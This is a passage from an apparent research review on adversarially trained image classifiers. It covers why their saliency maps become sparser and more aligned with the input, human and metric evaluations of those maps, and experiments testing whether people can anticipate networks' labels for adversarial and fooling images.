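| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | Linear | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | Linear | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For the linear models, penalising the weights works about as well as adversarial training, as the theory predicts. For the deep networks, it achieves much less. So the sparse maps of adversarially trained deep networks don't simply come from sparse weights, and a theory of them has to account for the gradient of the whole network.

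### Why robustness might align the gradient with the picture

A gradient can be sparse without resembling anything. Etmann and colleagues looked for a reason a gradient should resemble the input picture, and found one that holds exactly for the simplest classifiers.

Take a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, which chooses its label by the sign of $\langle x,w\rangle=\sum_i x_iw_i$. To change the label, an attacker must bring this score to zero. A step of length $r$ can change the score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so the distance from the picture to the decision boundary is

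$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,w\rangle|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between a picture and its saliency map by the same formula, with the gradient of the score in place of $w$. For this classifier the gradient is $w$, so the alignment equals the distance. Consider a picture with two pixels, $x=(3,4)$. With $w=(1,0)$, both are 3. With $w=(0.6,0.8)$, which points in the same direction as $x$, both are 5. No other classifier of this kind can be harder to attack at this picture, because the distance cannot exceed the length of $x$, which is 5.

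The equality fails when the classifier has a bias, a constant that it adds to the score. With $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and a bias of −2, the score falls from 5 to 3. The distance to the boundary is also 3, but the alignment is still 5. Linear classifiers also have the same gradient for every picture, so their saliency maps can't show a different dog for each photograph.

Most deep networks for images consist of many linear pieces, and within each piece a similar relation holds. Etmann and colleagues split each class's score into the part that comes from the picture, $\langle x,\nabla_x\Psi\rangle$, where $\Psi$ is the score, and a part that comes from the network's biases. If $g$ is now the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival, and $\beta$ is the biases' contribution to that gap, then

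$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|_2}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the distance to the boundary as estimated from the gradient. When the distance is large, at least one term on the right must be large too, but it can be the bias term. The ordinary saliency map adds further slack because it shows the gradient for the predicted class alone, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of the gap.

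To test how far the relation holds, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network at seven strengths of gradient regularisation. They attacked 1,000 pictures per model and compared the distance to the nearest successful attack with the alignment. On ImageNet, models with a higher median distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, the alignment rose with distance at first and then levelled off.

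Within a single MNIST model, the pictures with high alignment were also the ones that were hard to attack, but alignment and distance had no visible correlation within any of the ImageNet models. Errors in estimating the distance don't explain this, because the estimate agreed closely with the distance that a strong attack found. A clear saliency map for an ImageNet photograph therefore doesn't imply that the photograph is hard to attack. The rise in both medians shows that the penalty affects distance and alignment, but not that one causes the other.

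The two terms in the inequality help explain the difference between the datasets. As the ImageNet models became more robust, the alignment term's share of the right-hand side rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that regularisation made these networks more linear and so closer to the simple case. The MNIST networks behaved almost linearly at first, but once the median estimated distance passed about 2.4, the picture's contribution to the score gap suddenly fell from nearly all to less than half, and the alignment stopped rising at about the same point.

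The measure also ignores the sign of the match between the gradient and the picture. On ImageNet, the signed version had a median of about zero, so the match was negative for roughly half the photographs. Higher alignment on ImageNet means that both positive and negative matches were stronger, while the typical photograph's signed match changed little.

### A theorem about sparse gradients

The example with 100 pixels suggests that l-infinity training should produce sparse gradients. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with two layers and two classes. They minimise the sum of three things:

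- the ordinary loss on the training data;
- the average amount by which an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push the network's output towards the wrong label;
- weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda$.

The second item measures the change in the output, while ordinary adversarial training measures the change in the loss. The two are equivalent for certain simple losses, such as the absolute difference between an output and a label that both lie between 0 and 1. They differ for cross-entropy, the loss most people use, so the theorem covers a variant of adversarial training, not the original method of Mądry and colleagues.

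The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples $n$ and the number of neurons grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. These last two must shrink slowly and in proportion to each other. For example, one could use as many neurons as examples and set $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$, which gives 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. Lunk and colleagues also assume that the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the output, that always giving the same output is worse than the best possible classifier, and that some function that wide two-layer networks can approximate with bounded weights achieves the lowest possible loss. Each class must also have a continuous density, and the total density must be positive everywhere in the input region. Photographs fit this last condition poorly, since most arrangements of pixels are static that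 no camera would record.

Under these assumptions, some sequence of the best networks converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible loss. Several classifiers may share that lowest loss, and the limit is one that also minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the data density and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. The first term is the average l1 norm of the input gradient. The second term, the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, measures how much weight an infinitely wide two-layer network needs to compute $f$. As the budget vanishes, training no longer gives up accuracy for robustness, and the penalty only affects which of the equally accurate classifiers it selects. For other attacks, the dual of the attack's norm replaces the l1 norm.

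The l1 norm favours sparse gradients because, among gradients of equal length, it is smallest when only one pixel has a nonzero value, as in the example of the two linear classifiers. Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient to be zero for many inputs and sparse for those near the decision boundary. They illustrate this with points in a plane, where both labels are equally likely inside a central square, so every way of dividing the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there. Training on l-infinity attacks produced a short, smooth boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero component. The boundary from training on l2 attacks was also short and smooth, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both components were nonzero.

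### Tests on larger networks

The proof covers neither deep networks nor a fixed budget such as 8/255, so experiments have to show whether the prediction extends to them. One simple measure counts the gradient values below a threshold. It can mislead, because a defence that halves every value will push more of them under the threshold without making the map any more selective. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem:

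$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The score is 1 when only one value in the gradient is nonzero and 0 when all values have the same size. Doubling or halving the gradient doesn't change it. In the earlier example, the classifier that uses one pixel scores 1 and the one that uses all 100 equally scores 0.

Lunk and colleagues first trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave input gradients with a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and the variant that the theorem covers raised it to 0.22. Even these gradients are much closer to being spread evenly across the pixels than to being concentrated in a handful of them.

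The same trend appeared in ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, larger l-infinity training budgets went with a lower l1 norm and higher Hoyer sparsity. On CIFAR-10, even a budget small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged reduced the l1 norm considerably, and five training runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results. The ImageNet network's gradients were sparse only in the sense that most values were very close to zero, since very few were exactly zero.

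The most informative test used l2 attacks, for which the theory predicts no sparsity. Training the 18-layer network on these attacks changed its robust accuracy and the l1 norm of its gradients, but the gradients' Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly at larger budgets. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the l-infinity norm and not from robustness in general, though the test used only one architecture and one dataset.

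Results from Etmann and colleagues also suggest that something other than sparsity makes a gradient recognisable. They used an l2 penalty on the gradient, which doesn't favour sparse gradients, and their more robust ImageNet network still produced a much clearer map of a dog than their less robust one. They didn't measure sparsity, though, so this evidence is indirect.

### From sparse gradients to recognisable ones

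The norms can't account for the shape in a saliency map, because they ignore where the pixels are. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a map that shows a dog removes the dog but doesn't change the l1 norm, the l2 norm or the Hoyer sparsity. A penalty on any of these quantities therefore doesn't favour the dog over the shuffled version, so the shape has to come from the data or the structure of the network.

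Adversarial training can make the input gradient trace recognisable shapes partly because the model must stay accurate. If training removes weight from weak features, the remaining weight must lie on strong ones. In centred pictures of handwritten digits, the strong pixels are where one digit has a stroke and the other doesn't, so the remaining weights may well trace parts of a digit. This explanation works less well for photographs, because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame and no single pixel is a strong sign of one.

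The theorem also reveals little about the gradients that matter for targeted attacks. For more than two classes, Lunk and colleagues expect a penalty on each class's score for pictures of that class. But an attacker who wants a picture of a hummingbird classified as a goldfish follows the gradient of the goldfish score on that picture. Lunk and colleagues computed this gradient for one photograph, and another for the label "tennis ball". Both looked like noise in the ordinary network and were sparser and more structured in the adversarially trained networks. The theory would cover this case only if pictures of the different classes overlapped enough, and Lunk and colleagues leave the question open.

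Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured something closer to recognisability. For each of the datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained a second network to compress and rebuild pictures. Such a network rebuilds strange pictures less accurately than familiar-looking ones, so the distance between a picture and its rebuilt version indicates how unnatural the picture is. By this measure, successful l2 attacks on adversarially trained models produced more natural pictures than attacks on ordinary models, and training on stronger attacks increased the effect. Since an l2 attack follows the direction of the gradient, they concluded that adversarial training keeps the gradient closer to the directions in which real pictures differ from one another. They conjecture that it does so by changing the angle of the decision boundary,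 but tested this only on two-dimensional toy data.

Kim and colleagues also warn that a gradient that looks like the object may not explain the network's decision. Some older methods for drawing saliency maps produce sharp images because they partly reconstruct the input picture, regardless of what the network decided. The alignment measure has the same weakness, since a map that copied the photograph would get the highest possible score but explain nothing about the decision.

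## Whether people get better explanations from robust models

People rate the gradient maps of adversarially trained models above those of ordinary models, and some tests suggest that the bright pixels in the robust models' maps carry more information about the label. Researchers have hardly tested whether the maps help people predict what a model will do.

### Students' ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared ordinary models, adversarially trained models, and adversarially trained models with a smoothing step. This step blurs the values in an early layer of the network, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the layer's original values.

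The 65 graduate students in the study had each worked in computer vision for at least a year. They looked at raw gradient maps from three models for ten pictures from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. They saw one map per model for each picture, 60 in all, in random order and without knowing which model each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the map gave enough information and made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same picture side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

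| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

A rating of 3 is neutral, so adversarial training moved the average student from disagreeing with the statements to having no opinion. Smoothing added a third of a point to the rating for information and almost nothing to the rating for trust. In their comments, students often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarially trained ones sharper but incomplete. The study didn't test smoothing on an ordinary model, so it can't show whether people would like those maps just as much.

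Bhusal and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-10}$ for every pairwise difference, but their statistics don't quite match the study's design. With 65 students and 20 pictures, there should be 1,300 ratings per model. The test statistics and p-values for the comparison of all three models imply only 280. The tests also treat ratings from the same student as independent. A difference of almost a full point would probably still be significant under a stricter analysis, but the smoothed model's lead of 0.06 in trust might not be.

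### Radiologists' ratings

Doctors gave a similar verdict on medical images. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to score how well gradient maps guided them to the disease, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). They scored 100 images of each kind.

One of the models was trained with a variant of adversarial training that uses two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. During training, real pictures go through one set and adversarially altered pictures go through the other.

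| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, two sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists judged the maps against where the disease was, which makes their scores more informative than ratings of satisfaction. The best average, though, is only a little above the middle of the scale. A map can also lead a doctor to a tumour even when the model relied on something else in the scan.

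Han and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic performance on their main test data between the ordinary model and the robust one with two sets of layers, which produced better maps. The robust model did slightly worse on some diseases when they tested it on X-rays from another collection.

### Trust and accuracy

In the student study, the model with the better maps was less accurate. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 90.9% for the ordinary model to 80.5% for the adversarially trained one, and on Fashion-MNIST from 89.9% to 79.9%. The error rate roughly doubled on both datasets, while trust rose by about a point.

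The students rated single classifications without knowing which model had made them, and all three models may have been right about most of the 20 pictures, so the students' trust wasn't necessarily misplaced. But someone who used such maps to choose between the models would pick a less accurate one, at least for pictures that nobody had attacked. Bhusal and colleagues don't report separate ratings for correct and incorrect classifications, so we can't tell whether the maps helped students trust the correct ones.

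A student can also agree that a map gives enough information to understand a decision without understanding the decision. The students only rated the maps, which tests whether the maps seem plausible. To test understanding, the experimenter could cover part of the picture and ask the student what label the model would now give.

### Sparsity, stability and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues also measured the maps without human subjects, on 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three models had classified correctly. They used four measures:

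- Sparsity is the Gini index of the map, which is higher for sparser maps.
- Input-side stability is the structural similarity between the map for a picture and the map for a noisy copy that gets the same label.
- Output-side stability compares how much the map changes with how much the model's logits change. Lower scores are better.
- Faithfulness is a score called ROAD. The experimenter removes the pixels that the map marks as most important, fills the gaps with noisy estimates, and records how far the model's performance falls. A larger fall suggests that the model needed those pixels.

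These are the results for raw gradient maps, the kind that the students saw. ImageNette is a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side score (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
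| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side score (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side score (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as the theory of sparse gradients predicts for l-infinity attacks. The gain in sparsity on ImageNette was small, perhaps because that model was barely robust, labelling only 12.2% of attacked pictures correctly. Adversarial training also improved input-side stability on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further.

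Output-side stability got worse on every dataset. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this to mean that a robust model's map can change a good deal while its output hardly changes. They trace the stability of a map to the curvature of the model's score. For a network with a single layer, $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, they show that

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

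so the map can change quickly only if the slope of $H$ does or the weights are large. Adversarial training keeps the prediction steady but doesn't guarantee that the slope is steady too. They added the smoothing step to correct this. It lowered the output-side score from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary model still had the best score on all three datasets.

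The worse scores may come partly from the measure itself, which is

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\|(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,c\big)}$$

where $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the list of logits, $c$ is a small constant and $x'$ is any nearby picture with the same predicted label. Small changes to a picture should move a robust model's logits less, which makes the denominator smaller. The numerator divides the change at each pixel by the pixel's original value, and in a sparse map most of those values are close to zero. Both effects raise the score even if the map is no more erratic than before.

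Stability is separate from faithfulness. A method that produced the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. ROAD scores, which measure faithfulness directly, changed little with adversarial training. For raw gradients, the score rose on CIFAR-10, stayed the same on ImageNette and fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST. For integrated gradients, it rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST. By this measure, the maps that students rated a full point higher were at most slightly more faithful.

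### Whether the bright pixels matter

A different test found a much larger gap between robust and ordinary models. People who read a gradient map usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption as follows:

1. Train a model and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient of the predicted label's score.
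2. Make two masked copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each picture and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test pictures masked in the same way.

The result is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k)$$

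A positive value means pixels with large gradients are more useful for recognising the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary, since a network trained only on whole pictures may fail on masked ones simply because they look unusual.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels that looked most important on the map were less useful than those that looked least important. For ordinary networks of a simpler design, the difference was positive on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST the results were mostly no better than a random ranking.

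For adversarially trained models, the difference was positive on all four datasets and grew with the training budget. On SVHN with $k=10\%$, it was roughly 10 to 30 points higher than for ordinary networks. This result holds only when pixels are ranked by the size of the gradient. When Shah and colleagues ranked them by the signed gradient instead, the assumption failed for both kinds of model.

The test measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not how much the original network relied on them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume both networks learn the same features. The mask itself may also reveal the class. If a robust model's map traces the outline of a dog, the pattern of remaining pixels does too, and a new network could learn to recognise dogs from that pattern alone. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise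 instead of zeros, but the pattern might still be detectable against noise.

### Gradients where a digit could have been

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues made pictures in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Ordinary and robust models both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both kinds of model based their answers on the digit.

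The robust models' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the ordinary models' gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They hypothesize that the gradient for one picture also marks places where informative features appear in other pictures. To test this, they trained ordinary models on pictures that always had the digit at the top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit.

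Shah and colleagues also studied a simpler dataset that they could analyse mathematically. In one version, each input has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the label, and all the others are zero. An ordinary network had equally large gradients at all five possible positions, while a network trained to withstand l-infinity changes of 0.35 had a large gradient only at the position that held the label. They prove that, among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one classifier with the largest possible margin has the same gradient pattern as the ordinary network.

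A small example suggests why robustness prevents leakage here. Suppose a classifier adds up the first five values and answers with the sign of the total. For the input $(1,0,0,0,0)$ the total is 1. An attacker who lowers every value by 0.35 reduces the total to $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$, which changes the answer. Now suppose the classifier first sets every value from $-0.35$ to $0.35$ to zero. After the same attack the total is 0.65, and the answer stays the same. This classifier's gradient is zero at the four positions that hold zero, because tiny changes there have no effect. How adversarial training suppresses leakage in large image networks is still an open question.

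Whether the ordinary gradient is unfaithful depends on what people take it to show. It correctly shows that the score would respond to small changes in the block without the digit. Shah and colleagues accept that this makes sense in hindsight, but point out that people use saliency maps to find the parts of a picture that led to the prediction. Someone who read the map this way would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the square pattern. On these pictures, the robust model's map better shows what the prediction depends on.

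### Other kinds of saliency map

The advantage of robust models seems limited to maps based on the input gradient. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine saliency-map methods to 12 ImageNet networks: five ordinary, five adversarially trained, and two trained on a mixture of real and adversarial images.

The first test was whether the maps pointed to the main object, as marked by boxes that people had drawn around it. Robust models did significantly better than ordinary ones with the three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with the other methods. Some of those other methods hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes, while others, such as GradCAM, build a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer.

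Averaged over the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, GradCAM located the object in 62.3% of pictures and the raw gradient in 47.0%. Changing the method may therefore improve a map's ability to locate the object more than changing the model. Adversarial training also lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures from 76.2% to 56.3%. The two networks trained on the mixture were about as accurate as the ordinary one, and their maps located objects better than the ordinary network's but less well than the robust one's.

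A map that points to the object is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since the model may have relied on the background. Nourelahi and colleagues also used two popular scores based on the model's own output. Deletion removes the most important pixels first, and the score is better if the probability of the predicted label falls quickly. Insertion adds the most important pixels to a blank picture, and the score is better if the probability rises quickly. Robust models did better on Deletion and worse on Insertion with every type of map tested.

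The models' confidence explains these results. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. When the probability starts low, the area under its curve is small in both tests, which counts as good for Deletion and bad for Insertion. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average Deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't a fair way to compare models that differ in confidence. Comparisons of ROAD scores may have a related problem, because missing pixels may affect one model more than another, regardless of their maps.

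Findings about photographs also may not apply to other kinds of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful where robust features don't correspond to patterns people can perceive. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a benefit outside vision, where its robustly trained models gave more consistent explanations than ordinary ones and relied on fewer features. Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful, however.

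### Using explanations to predict a network

Nourelahi and colleagues suggest that one of the most objective tests of a saliency map would be whether it improves people's performance at a task, but they considered human studies too expensive for so many combinations of model and method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test with a robust model, though not with saliency maps. They asked people to predict how strongly single units inside a network, each one channel of a layer, would respond to different pictures.

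People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time. The 18 example images were photographs in one condition and synthetic images in the other. A program makes each synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly following the gradient that increases or decreases the unit's response. For each model and condition, 63 people completed 40 trials each, covering 84 units.

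The comparison included an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. With synthetic examples, people predicted the robust network's units significantly better than the ordinary network's. They also predicted its units significantly better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet, an older design. This fits the evidence on gradients, because following an undefended network's gradient tends to produce adversarial patterns that mean nothing to people.

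Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network. With photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. So robustness seems to have improved the synthetic images as explanations without making the units much easier to understand.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses. When they chose slightly less extreme photographs for two other networks, people with synthetic examples did little better than chance. They didn't run this harder version with the robust network, so the robust network's advantage may not extend to more typical photographs.

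No experiment seems to have tested whether saliency maps from robust models help people predict a classifier's labels better than maps from undefended models. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) comes close, but it varies the explanations instead of the models. Its subjects used sparse, faithful or robust explanations to predict a model's output or work out how changing the input would affect that output. Here, a robust explanation is one that stays much the same for similar inputs.

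For the most part, only the best performers benefited from the explanations as the researchers had expected. In the task about changed inputs, some people given robust explanations did well by learning strategies that didn't use them, perhaps because explanations that never changed were easy to ignore. Adversarial training tends to make saliency maps sparser and more stable, but these results suggest that such maps won't automatically help people predict a model's behavior.

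*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies prediction tasks to language models. People and language models acting as judges predict a model's behaviour in two phases, and the researchers can then measure how much its explanations help. The same design would suit robust image classifiers. People would guess a model's label for an altered picture, once without the saliency map and once with it, and the experimenter would compare how much the map improved their guesses for robust and ordinary models.

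## How experiments ask people about machine errors

How often people agree with a machine depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. In one set of experiments with the same 48 pictures, people chose a network's label 74% of the time when they had two labels to choose from and 10% of the time when they had 48. Ross and Doshi-Velez let subjects type in digits, while most later experimenters offered a pair or a list of labels, so the percentages from these studies can't be compared directly.

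### What different questions measure

The wording of a question and the answers it allows can change whether a person seems to agree with a machine's error, even if the picture looks the same to them each time. Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 0 until a network labels it 3. A person who can type any label might type 0, which the experimenter could report as a disagreement. If the only options are 3 and 7, the same person may choose 3 because of a faint curve on one side, and the experimenter could report an agreement. If the experimenter asks whether 3 is a reasonable answer, the person may notice the curve and say yes, and the experimenter could report a legitimate error.

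Free labelling doesn't suggest answers to people, so a match with the network's label is strong evidence that they see what the label describes. It works well for digits, but with photographs, people may write "dog" where the network's label is a breed, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as a match. A list of labels avoids this problem but may suggest objects that people would never have thought of. With only two labels, the result depends on how well the alternative to the network's label fits the picture.

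People who rate a machine's answer see it before they judge, so they may accept a label they would not have thought of. Ratings therefore test whether people find an error reasonable, while free labelling tests whether they would make it themselves, and an error that passes either test would be legitimate.

Experimenters can also show people the perturbation without the photograph. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations from 270 networks for each photograph and asked people to pick the original photograph's class from a list of 20. People were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that averaged perturbations can contain recognisable shapes, but not that the altered photographs would mislead anyone.

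### The dispute about fooling images

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) mainly studied fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made the patterns with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies pictures and keeps the variants that raise the network's confidence. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for most experiments. They told participants that a machine had given the pictures surprising labels, asked them to guess those labels, and concluded that people could anticipate the machine's answers.

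In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They argued that the agreement was real but weak and depended on the choice of pictures and labels.

The table below gives both groups' summaries of the original experiments. The third column shows the share of subjects whom Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing with the machine more often than chance. The fourth shows Dujmović and colleagues' figure for the average share of pictures on which subjects agreed with the machine. The last column corrects that average for guessing.

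| Pictures and options | Chance | Subjects above chance | Mean agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% | 48% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% | 23% |
| Fooling images: guess the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% | 8% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% | 8% |
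| Static-like images: match one of eight to a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% | 19% |
| Altered digits: any digit except the original | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% | 6% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 50% | 87% | 73.5% | 47% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 50% | 83% | 59.6% | 19% |

The correction assumes that people either know the network's answer or guess blindly. If they know it for a share $r$ of the pictures and guess among $m$ options for the rest, their agreement is $a=r+(1-r)/m$, so

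$$r=\frac{a-1/m}{1-1/m}$$

The third and fourth columns differ so much because of how Zhou and Firestone counted subjects. They counted everyone who matched the network on two or more pictures as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network once on average, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of such guessers would be counted as agreeing. Nearly 90% of the actual subjects were counted as agreeing, which is good evidence that agreement was above chance. However, none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

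Agreement also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. One fooling image looked like its label, a chain-link fence. Others had features that fitted several labels, such as the repeated rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. When people guessed the network's label from the full list, their most common choice was wrong for 75% of the images.

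People can often choose the network's label from two options without recognising anything in the picture. Suppose someone can always narrow the 48 labels down to ten that fit the picture, including the network's, but then has to guess. With all 48 labels available, they would agree with the network 10% of the time, about what the experiments found. With only the network's label and a random alternative, the alternative would fall outside the ten about 81% of the time, so they would agree on about 90% of the pictures. With the network's label and three alternatives that all fit the picture, agreement would fall to 25%. Real subjects agreed 74% of the time with two labels, so they didn't narrow the list this reliably, but the example shows how agreement depends on the alternatives offered.

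A person might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because the picture shows a yellow blob. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem, so in their second experiment the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel". Agreement with the network fell from 74% to 62% but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the network was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice wasn't necessarily the label people would find hardest to rule out.

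They then chose ten of the fooling images and picked three competing labels for each by eye. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". A group of 100 people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A separate group of 100 saw the same images with random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

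Offering alternative labels that also fit the picture was bound to lower agreement, because people have no reason to prefer the network's label when another fits just as well. The result still shows that the pictures rarely suggest a single label to people, while the network gave its label more than 99% confidence when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

However, comparing the network's confidence with the percentage of people who chose each label can be misleading. Zhou and Firestone point out that the softmax function at the end of a network can turn one label's modest lead into near-certainty, and might do the same to people's votes. But softmax never changes which label comes first, so it can't explain why people's most common choice differed from the network's for three quarters of the fooling images.

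The choice of pictures mattered too. In the other new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues tried these variations:

- They asked 100 people which of five fooling images for each label looked most and least like the labelled object. New subjects agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst. Choosing the images by resemblance made a gap likely, but the network was equally confident about both sets.
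- They compared fooling images for ImageNet and MNIST networks, with ten labels to choose from. Agreement was about 26% for the ImageNet images and close to the 10% chance level for the MNIST ones.
- They made static-like images by running a repeated gradient attack on random noise. People had to pick which of three such images matched a label and did no better than chance. No single image produced agreement significantly above chance.
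- They chose 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still agreed with the networks less often than chance when the other labels fitted the picture.

The experiment with static-like images differs from Zhou and Firestone's, in which people matched all eight images at rates above chance. The evolutionary algorithm made those eight images, and Zhou and Firestone note that a small object is sometimes visible in the middle. Images that look like television static can differ in whether they contain anything people can find.

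Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may fail to read some attacks only because the changes are too small for their eyes to detect. Dujmović and colleagues answer that limited eyesight can't explain why the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable fooling images, or why networks also fail after obvious changes to an object's colour or pose.

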